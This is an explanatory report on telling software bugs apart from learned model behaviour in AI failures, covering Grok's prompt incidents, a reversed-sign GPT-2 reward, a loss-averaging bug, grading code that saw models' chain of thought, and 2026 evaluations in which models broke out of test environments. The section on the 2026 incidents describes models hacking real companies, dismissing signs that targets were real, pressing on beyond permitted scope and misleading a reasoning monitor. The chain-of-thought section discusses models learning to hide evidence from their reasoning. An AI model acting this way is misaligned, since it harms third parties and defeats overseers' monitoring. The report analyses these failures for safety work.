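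The method is also expensive when the effect is small. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and the 3% drop means three percentage points, the calculation used for Anthropic's server faults gives about 1,400 questions per version before the drop exceeds two standard errors. For a prompt with eleven lines, the complete version and the eleven shortened ones would need about 17,000 answers. (Using the same questions for every version reduces the noise and so the number.)

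Running many evaluations also makes false alarms more likely. If engineers run 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Anthropic found its drop on one evaluation and did not say how many it had run. The drop appeared on two models, which makes a false alarm less likely. Withdrawing the word limit was sensible even without certainty, since the limit was not essential.

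### Why a company might prefer to call it a bug

A company that has fixed a bug can say that the danger is over. If the cause is the model's training, the company may have to retrain the model, and customers may wonder what else it has learned. After the July failure, Engadget reports, the Grok account told a user that "MechaHitler was a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*, Musk called the cause "a system prompt regression". A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work.

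The word also draws attention away from decisions. xAI reactivated old code by accident, but someone chose to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. An explanation that covers only the accident can be accurate and still omit that choice.

The explanations also changed within days. On 8 July the Grok account blamed "an earlier model iteration", an explanation the chatbot may have made up. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. By 12 July the company was blaming deprecated code, and Musk was blaming the foundation model. Each explanation implies a different fix, but they can all be partly right, since a compliant model with bad material in its weights would react badly to instructions to match a hateful thread.

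Companies sometimes attribute problems to their own decisions rather than to bugs. Google blamed its own tuning. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) called the problem a "bug", though Raghavan's post does not use that word. Anthropic described two of its three changes as its own decisions, but some readers doubted its motives. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to save money and that "latency" was an excuse. The company's report mentions the cost of resuming a session but describes it as a cost to users, and outsiders cannot tell whether saving money or reducing latency mattered more to Anthropic.

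Blaming the model can also be convenient. When Musk complained about the foundation model, he promised that the next one would be much better. Outsiders can test such claims only if they have the exact text the model received and continued access to the same model. The New York Times had both, so it could rerun Grok's old prompts. For the 16 hours in July, xAI published the added lines but not the conversations it used in its tests, and for the May incident it did not even publish the line.

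## Training runs that went wrong through coding errors

Deleting a wrong line from a system prompt stops it from doing further harm, but fixing a coding error in training doesn't repair a model already trained with it. A clear published example is the reversed reward that OpenAI researchers reported in 2019.

### The reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a cheerful style. People read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive one. A scoring model trained on these choices, called the reward model, then guided GPT-2's training.

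The score alone is a poor guide, because a model that pursues nothing else drifts out of ordinary language. When the team trained GPT-2 for cheerfulness with no check on this, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

*R* = *r* − *β* × log(*π* / *ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to that continuation, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gave it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is 100 times as likely as the original to write some text, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the text loses about 4.6 × *β* points. People judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

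Then a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their explanation is easiest to follow if the first reversal applied to all of *R*, including the penalty. On its own, that reversal would then have rewarded the model for drifting. The second reversal restored the penalty's original sign, so only the score was reversed.

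| What the program maximises | Effect on drifting | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| *r* − penalty (as intended) | Discouraged | Fluent and cheerful |
| −*r* + penalty (whole reward reversed) | Encouraged | Gibberish |
| −*r* − penalty (the actual bug) | Discouraged | Fluent, of the kind people rated worst |

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. With the correct signs, the optimal model writes each text with a probability proportional to *ρ*e^(*r*/*β*), where *ρ* is the original model's probability of writing the text, *r* is the text's score and *β* is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the original model writes cheerful text 10% of the time (score 2), plain text 89.9% of the time (score 0) and sexually explicit text 0.1% of the time (score −4). Correct training would raise the cheerful share to 86%. Reversing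 only the score would raise the explicit share from 0.1% to 77%. If the penalty were reversed too, the model would do best by always writing something the original almost never wrote. A random string with a probability of one in 10³⁰ would earn about 35 points, against about 7 for the explicit text.

The model began writing explicit text because the instructions had told people to treat such content as strongly negative, even in a cheerful continuation. It soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep while the program ran and discovered the problem only when training finished.

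The team suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line. With it, any of the people rating the text could have halted the training. This works only if someone is reading what the model currently writes. The team also ran experiments in which people rated only the original model's text, and those raters would not have seen anything wrong.

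Retellings have simplified the story. *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, a LessWrong post about a video on the incident, attributes it to "flipping a single minus sign". There may well have been only one mistaken line, but the result depended on its effect on both the score and the penalty.

### The wrong average

A smaller arithmetic mistake can go unnoticed for years because training still appears normal. A training program calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the tokens in its training text. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The program processes texts in batches, and large batches need a lot of memory. Gradient accumulation saves memory by processing several small batches in turn, adding up their gradients and adjusting the weights only at the end. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and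 the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) explains that engineers assumed four batches of eight texts would give exactly the same result as one batch of 32.

In common training libraries they did not. Someone named Zhaofeng had found the discrepancy in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Days later, Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, traced it to the way the libraries averaged the loss. (They work on Unsloth, a program for adapting existing models.)

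Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of 30, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct loss is the average over all 100 tokens, 120 divided by 100, or 1.2. The libraries instead averaged within each batch, which gave 3 and 1, and then averaged those two numbers to get 2. Every token should count equally, but this method gives each token in the short batch nine times as much influence on the weights as each token in the long one.

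Daniel and Michael found a higher loss whenever they used more accumulation, and offer a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss. Their proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which means short texts have a higher loss per token. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be too high or too low. If the short batch in the example had a loss of 1 per token and the long one had 3, the correct loss would be 2.8 and the faulty one would still be 2.

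The error disappears if every small batch has the same number of tokens, so their claim that it harmed "everyone's training" is overstated. But it affected more than just people with small computers, because large runs that divide batches among many chips use the same technique.

To measure the effect on the weights, they also trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, with different amounts of accumulation. They compared each result with the weights from a full batch. The distance between the two sets of weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as accumulation increased, while rounding errors alone produced a distance of 0.0068. The fault therefore changed the trained weights, but this does not show whether any finished model gave noticeably worse answers.

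Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes a repair to Transformers, its widely used library. The default loss calculation, built into each model's code, averaged over one small batch at a time. The new version divides by the total number of tokens in all the batches. The maintainers prepared the correction in less than 24 hours. They described the old behaviour as mostly a default that users were supposed to change, but said it had "caught" them "by surprise". By the working test it was a software fault, since everyone involved meant accumulation to match a full batch.

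According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the fix works with a custom loss calculation only if that code uses the total token count. Otherwise, the training program still divides by the number of small batches. A related error turned up in another training library, DeepSpeed, in August 2026. When a loss combined two passes through the same model, the library divided the gradient from one pass by the number of small batches and left the other at full size, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*.

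### Scoring code that read the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Reading it is useful only if training does not reward the model for how its reasoning looks. If the scoring code can see the reasoning, a model that mentions a forbidden shortcut may lose points for mentioning it and learn to take the shortcut without saying so.

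In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed such an error in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's policy was to keep the model's reasoning hidden from the code that calculated rewards, but a "technical error" gave that code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

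Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considered it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In a separate test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that it was not hiding information in its choice of words. However, the error would be more likely to teach a model to leave information out of its reasoning, which a paraphrase would not reveal.

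Monitoring during training was a poor way to find this fault. Anthropic checks episodes for cheating and other bad behaviour by the model, but the mistake was in what the scoring code received, so the model's behaviour could look normal. The company also checks training tasks before using them. It said these checks had caught many problems but not all, and that errors in building the tasks may have contributed to some of the bad behaviour it saw in early use.

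*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a separate, earlier error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. It also mentions exposure of Opus 4's reasoning, which seems to have resulted from unclear priorities rather than a coding error.

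Redwood Research thinks somebody could have found the larger error by reading the exact input to the scoring code in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 0.02%. If only 0.01% are faulty, 100 samples would miss the error 99% of the time, and engineers would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it once. For such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, but says it is speculating about how the company works. It also acknowledges that a representative sample may not exist before the first full training run.

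OpenAI made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI built a system to detect when models used as graders had seen the reasoning of the model being trained, and ran it on past training runs. It found that this had happened in some of them, including in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company's measure of how well people can monitor the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

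The reviewer at Redwood Research, who had seen a draft and discussed it with OpenAI's staff, said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. A rare effect is still possible. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the exposed episodes and the grader marked it down each time, that would affect 15 episodes in every million. This is too few to move an average, but a very large training run might still contain enough of them to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer personally estimated the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this sort at perhaps 3%. The review also warns against concentrating on this one error, because models can learn to leave such evidence out of their reasoning in other ways, such as by training on the output of earlier models.

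### Missing denominators

The 8% and 1.5% figures are the shares of particular training runs that an error affected. Neither company has said how many runs it checked and found clean, so nobody can calculate how often training code contains a serious error.

Researchers are also more likely to publish unusual cases. The 2019 researchers reported their bug because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". If the reversed sign had produced gibberish, they would probably have discarded the model and restarted the run. Such mistakes could be common without appearing in any paper. Open libraries are easier to study because anyone can inspect the code, but even there three years passed between Zhaofeng's discovery and a general fix.

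### A wrong sign in a far more capable system

GPT-2 could do no more than write offensive text. Some writers on AI safety have asked what the same sign error would do in a system powerful enough to pursue its goals against human opposition. Such a system might kill everyone as a side effect if its goal were arbitrary, but if its goal were human welfare with the sign reversed, it might keep people alive to make them suffer.

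In his 2017 Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for any outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. He argues that the design of an artificial general intelligence should be "widely separated in the design space" from any design that could lead to such an outcome. For example, builders might give a system an exact representation of human values before they are certain that it will pursue them properly. A complete account of what people value also identifies what they would find most terrible, so a small error could be enough to aim the system at the worst outcome. On this principle, builders of an early system should not give it the complete account.

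Another remedy is to add a decoy to the system's objective. The system would maximise *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* imposes an enormous penalty on something harmless that nobody cares about, such as printing a certain meaningless number. Suppose *V* runs from −100 to 100 and printing the number scores −1,000. If an error reverses the sign of the whole of *U*, the system gains far more from printing the number than from hurting people. It might still use up the world's resources on printing, which would be a catastrophe, but a less severe one than if it had tried to hurt people.

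The decoy fails if the error reverses only *V*, because the system would then avoid printing the number and pursue the worst outcome for people. The 2019 bug was similar in that it reversed the score but left the penalty working as intended. A system that could revise its own goals might also delete the decoy, since the harmless event would hardly ever happen unless someone had listed it as the worst thing possible.

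Leaving out *V* also has a drawback, because developers need some way to teach a system what to avoid. The instruction to rate explicit text very low was sensible, and it became a description of the target only because of the bug.

Many people doubt that an error reversing a system's objective could survive until release, because most bugs have subtler effects and anyone who read a few samples should notice a complete reversal. This is a good reason to think the risk is small if the system can do nothing until its developers have inspected it. It is less reassuring if the system can act during training, or if the error arrives in an update to a system already in use. Today's chatbots also have no explicit formula for human values that a single error could reverse after training, although their training code still contains rewards whose signs could be flipped by mistake. Nobody has a credible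 estimate of the probability, so the argument for taking the risk seriously rests mostly on how bad the outcome would be.

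## Misconfigured test environments in the 2026 intrusions

Testing a model before release protects the public only if the model cannot reach outside systems during the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during tests by Irregular, an Israeli company that examines AI models for security risks. The test environment had internet access that it should not have had.

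The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario, such as an attack on a made-up company, and must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. AI companies use these exercises to measure how well a new model can hack, so they switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks. With the filters off, the exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach any real systems.

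### A prompt that contradicted the network

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of one of its own test environments, and two days later Anthropic began checking its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. Four of the six runs used the same exercise and affected the same organisation. In every case Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the internet was accessible.

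Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the open connection. It did not explain what each side had understood. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company sometimes gives models controlled internet access on purpose, because real attackers use the internet, and that it now plans a clearer process for agreeing the set-up of each exercise with its customers. Perhaps one company treated internet access as an option while the other assumed it was off. If so, the fault resembles the mismatched units that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

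This was an ordinary software fault by the working test, because the setting did not do what the engineers meant. It was also latent, since according to Irregular the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. They tended to leave it when something else in the exercise went wrong. One target machine had a 24-hour limit and shut down while the model was still attacking it. In another exercise, Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, but it matched a little-known real web address. The model found the real site after failing to get the flag from the simulated one.

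The route to the internet also varied between exercises. In one, the model's machine had direct access. In another, the model got online with credentials it found during the task, and in a third it went through the machines it was attacking. In the last two cases, an engineer who tested the connection only from the model's starting point could have concluded that the environment was isolated.

Nobody noticed the intrusions for months. Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, with thousands of simulations or more. The exercises call for attacks, so ordinary security alarms flag legitimate runs too. Anthropic generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The first two victims it managed to contact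 had not noticed the intrusions either.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the July review had missed because the search left out a batch of transcripts. The incident happened in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the testing partner in this case too. Staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

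### Irregular's explanation

Three other companies had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had reached the internet and exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name. Meta confirmed a case in early August. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of it from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts.

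Google's case became public only in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public records. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google had kept quiet because Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real, and Google thought this showed that its safety measures had worked.

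Irregular has not said how many cases there were. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes a spokesperson who called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected. A week later, Irregular's post traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that the first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular may have meant one family of exercises with a shared environment. Engineers can fix a fault in a single exercise by withdrawing it, but a fault in a shared environment affects every exercise that uses it.

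Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave his explanation at a London conference on 3 November 2026. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended" and reports that he blamed human error and time pressure. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took place on "the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day of discovery, because the earliest known incident happened about six months before that.

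Lahav has an interest in this account, as companies generally do when they call a failure a bug. The firms whose models broke into other people's systems are his customers, and Globes reports that Irregular was valued at $450 million in its last funding round. His co-founder Omer Nevo says in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* that the company lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them grew stronger.

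He does blame his own staff, though, and his explanation matches what Anthropic and OpenAI reported. Its main weakness is a lack of detail. Bloomberg notes that his 11,000-word post in August did not address the technical specifics. Outsiders still don't know which control was missing, who should have switched it on, or why no check caught the mistake.

### What the models did with the open connection

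Anthropic's view was at first close to Lahav's. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's training, since the prompt had misled Claude about the internet. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims on the models' written reasoning.

The configuration error partly explains the intrusions. They would almost certainly not have happened with the connection closed, and Anthropic accepts this. But the open connection only put real companies within reach. Whether a model attacked them, and whether it continued after signs that they were real, also depended on the model.

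Anthropic's researchers replayed the incidents. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed some of the text, and had the model continue from there many times to see whether it behaved differently.

| Model | What it did in the original run | What the replays found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays with any action against the site from 69% to 23%; a direct prohibition cut it to zero |
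| Mythos 5 | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Stronger hints made no clear difference; a plain statement that the host was real ended the original plan every time |
| Internal research model | Wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way. In replays from just before the model committed to its plan, stronger hints increased how often it acknowledged that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

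Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but was mistaken about whether it had permission to attack. When researchers asked it during replays whether it was authorised to attack, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

The research model's decision to stop was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see, but the replays suggest that it was partly luck, which is also a reason for caution about Gemini. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the company does not regard its behaviour as misalignment, meaning acting against what its developers want. This is a good result, but three cases are a small sample, and Gemini had already entered the systems when it stopped.

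Irregular argues that the main incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real website had such poor security that most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about hacking skill, but it does not explain why some models stopped and others continued.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that compares the models more directly, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The scenario was the same, so the gap must come largely from the models. The absolute rates are less reliable because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly in this exercise, that something about the situation was fake.

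### Where the two causes mix

Some of the models' persistence had an ordinary software cause. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine. When researchers replayed the research model's incident with a working way to end the task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its target was down.

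Faults in training may also have shaped the models' behaviour. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. Defects in some of these tasks had blocked the intended solution, and the model guessed passwords or invented data instead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a month-long freeze in the spring, staff flagged more than 10% of the company's training environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration.

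The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models ever did. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that they did so in Mythos 5. The mild forms of the behaviour did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no definite root cause.

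Anthropic regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks it. It had trained another version on these tasks before release, but chose the one without them partly because staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The Mythos 5 incident therefore involved a deliberate trade-off as well as a wrong network setting, a false statement in a prompt and possible defects in training tasks.

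As with prompt lines that do harm only in combination, there is no single cause here, and the blame can't sensibly be divided into percentages. Closing the connection was the easiest and most reliable repair available, but it works only against this kind of accident. A correct setting would not by itself have prevented two other incidents in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that reached Hugging Face by getting around the controls meant to isolate them. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and models used it for actions outside the exercise.

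### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It has resumed them under new rules. Before every evaluation, testers should verify that the environment is sealed and the exercise is solvable. They should also ask the model itself to look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. A monitoring program should then watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

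Under another rule, prompts should now tell the model not to access the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

Better wording may not be enough in long runs. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its permitted targets immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A clear rule at the start might have kept the model in the simulation, but the replays did not test this, and it would be unwise to depend on it.

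One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When the reasoning was left out, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It also checked its own test environments and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

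Irregular plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, since anyone can register a matching web address after the exercise is written. It is also expanding human review of the models' actions. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and stopping conditions. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

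Short records of the incidents leave out most of this detail. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, gives misconfigured test environments as the only cause. Anyone who counted causes from that entry would class the incidents as software faults and miss the part the models' behaviour played.

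## Counting causes: incident records and bug catalogues

A report on one incident can show how a fault did harm, but to find out how often ordinary faults are to blame, researchers need many incidents and consistent labels for their causes. The companies that run AI services hold most incident records, and engineers at Google and Microsoft have published counts from theirs. Outsiders work from public status pages or the bug reports of open-source projects.

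### Outages of one pipeline at Google

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. Such a pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on it and passes the result to the servers, over and over again. (Underwood is the engineer who later ran reliability at Anthropic.)

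They sorted the outages by whether each had to do with machine learning, and by whether it had to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, whose parts run on many machines and have to coordinate. They concluded that most outages did not centre on machine learning and had more to do with the distributed character of the pipeline.

*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 outages, or 62.5%, had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many of the 60 came from errors in scheduling the pipeline's steps or in joining data from several sources. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by McGlohon, another Google engineer, gives different figures for the same work, with 30% of the outages "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". Thirty per cent of 96 is about 29 outages, whereas the course notes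 leave 36. The other seven may have involved machine learning without being inherent to it. Either way, most of the outages were not about machine learning.

The figures in the talk qualify the point about distribution. The share of outages that were neither distributed nor machine-learning outages was between roughly 30%, if the two groups did not overlap, and 60%, if every machine-learning outage was also a distributed one. Those outages were plain faults that could have happened in almost any program.

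The count of 60 may also understate ordinary software faults. The course notes' list of failures specific to machine learning includes data-processing problems and changes to the training pipeline that engineers forget to copy to the serving pipeline. The second is training–serving skew, which is a software fault by the working test, since nobody meant the two pipelines to differ. According to the notes, a large share of what looks like a change in the outside world on a monitoring screen also comes from internal errors, such as a badly filled gap in the data or the wrong version of a model.

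This count covers only one pipeline at one company, from before chatbots were common. According to the course notes, software's share of failures should fall as tools for running models improve. That is plausible, but it can't be checked against later counts, which use different categories.

### Severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's GPT models for its customers and records incidents in a central database. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses two samples from it. The broad sample has hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, selected by service name or by words such as "GPT" in the incident title. To study causes, the researchers used a much smaller sample of severe incidents that had a detailed root cause analysis and were not false alarms. Company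 policy prevented them from publishing its size.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 40% of the severe incidents and used them to draw up categories. They refined the categories on another 20%, then labelled the remaining 40%. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on causes was 0.93, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They repeated the process several times and reported the round with the highest agreement, so the figure somewhat overstates the method's reliability.

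| Cause | Share of severe incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Maintenance problems such as worn-out chips (17.8%), networks (4.7%), storage (4.7%) |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings (13.1%), updates that clash with other settings (6.4%), missing settings and rigid limits (5.0%) |
| Code | 21.5% | Missing checks on data (6.7%), badly handled errors (6.3%), bugs across several systems (6.3%), filter bugs (2.2%) |
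| Customers' usage | 14.1% | For example, a customer's queries that overloaded the processors |
| Operator error | 12.7% | For example, outdated components or expired credentials |

Of the incidents, 85.9% came from Microsoft's own code, settings, hardware and staff, and the rest came from customers' mistakes. This is weak evidence that ordinary faults dominate, because the scheme has no category for the model itself. The researchers would have had to file any incident caused by the model's weights under one of these five headings.

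The gap hardly matters for most of the sample. In 49.8% of the incidents the service became slow or partly unavailable, and in 35.7% something failed to deploy, such as a model that a customer had adapted. Learned behaviour rarely causes either problem. The gap matters a great deal for the remaining 14.5%, in which the service ran but returned invalid output. Chen and colleagues include made-up statements and irrelevant answers in this group, and a model can produce both when all the software works. Some of these cases may be counted under customers' usage, because engineers sometimes told customers to change prompts that had produced unexpected content.

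Ordinary faults certainly caused part of the 14.5%. The paper mentions defective chips that produced gibberish. Malfunctioning content filters account for 3.8% of all severe incidents, and bugs in the filters' code account for only 2.2%. At least 1.6% must therefore be filter failures with another cause, perhaps a wrong setting.

People rather than automated monitors detected 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. These figures cover the broad sample, not the severe incidents alone. The monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8% elsewhere. One explanation is that bad answers are hard to detect automatically, and the researchers say that users often reported the invalid output. Another is that the services were new. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from ones built for other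 purposes. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Engineers ended only 7.6% of the severe incidents by changing code, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. In one of these cases, people could hide instructions to the model in invisible characters, so engineers added code to remove them. More often, engineers improvised a temporary measure (22.4%), waited while the service recovered on its own (19.7%) or rolled back to an earlier version (15.2%). The 7.6% counts only code changes that stopped the immediate trouble, so the share of faults that needed a code change may be different.

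The data end in February 2024, before agents that run tools for hours were in wide use. Incidents rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the shares probably describe the year after that release better than the whole period.

### A newer Microsoft count with other categories

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, counted 156 incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. All were in the service that runs trained models for customers, and all had a severity of 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (mildest). Two people tested draft labelling rules, and then five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. A second labelling of 31 incidents agreed with the first about 90% of the time.

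They attributed 94 of the incidents (60%) to the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and runs its calculations. They attributed another 31 (20%) to infrastructure, 25 (16%) to model configuration and 6 (4%) to operations.

The 60% of incidents attributed to the engine includes failures that may not be bugs. About 69% of the engine's share, or roughly 65 incidents, were timeouts or exhausted resources, terms that describe what happened but not why. A request can time out because of a bug or because the company has too few chips for the number of customers, and the paper describes these incidents as largely a matter of delays and chip capacity. When chips are short, the code may be working as intended. A chip shortage is an ordinary operational problem, not learned behaviour, but no reviewer could find it by reading the code.

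The two Microsoft papers cannot be used to calculate changes over time because they categorize causes differently. Infrastructure's share seems to fall from 27% to 20%, but the newer paper counts misconfigured deployment templates as infrastructure, whereas Chen and colleagues would presumably have counted them as configuration. The older scheme also has no category for the engine.

The severe incidents of 2025 were also nearly all obvious failures. Each of the 156 has an HTTP error code, the number a web server sends back when a request fails, and 115 have code 500, a general server error. Five of the 25 configuration incidents, about 19%, involved wrong output caused by misconfiguration. A misrouting like Anthropic's, which returned no error code, would probably not have entered this sample.

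Automatic systems detected 74% of these incidents, compared with 61.7% in the broad sample that ended in 2024. Microsoft's monitoring may have improved, but incidents that produce error codes are also the easiest to detect, and the older sample included many that produced none.

Three months is also a short period. Google's *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) analysed three years of outages in services with billions of users and describes them as sporadic and spiky. Outages from a single type of cause, such as experiments or machine learning, were often even more extreme than the totals. One bad month can therefore considerably change each cause's share of a small sample. In Microsoft's sample, severity-2 incidents peaked in May.

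### One cause for each incident

Both Microsoft teams gave each incident a single cause. If an incident had several, Chen and colleagues chose the one most prominent in the records, and Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that came earliest in the summary.

Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 shows how much a single cause label can leave out. Under the older Microsoft scheme, the outage could count as a configuration update (the changed permissions), a code bug (the query), a rigid limit (on the file's size) or a badly handled error. Under the newer rule, the label would depend on how the writer began the summary.

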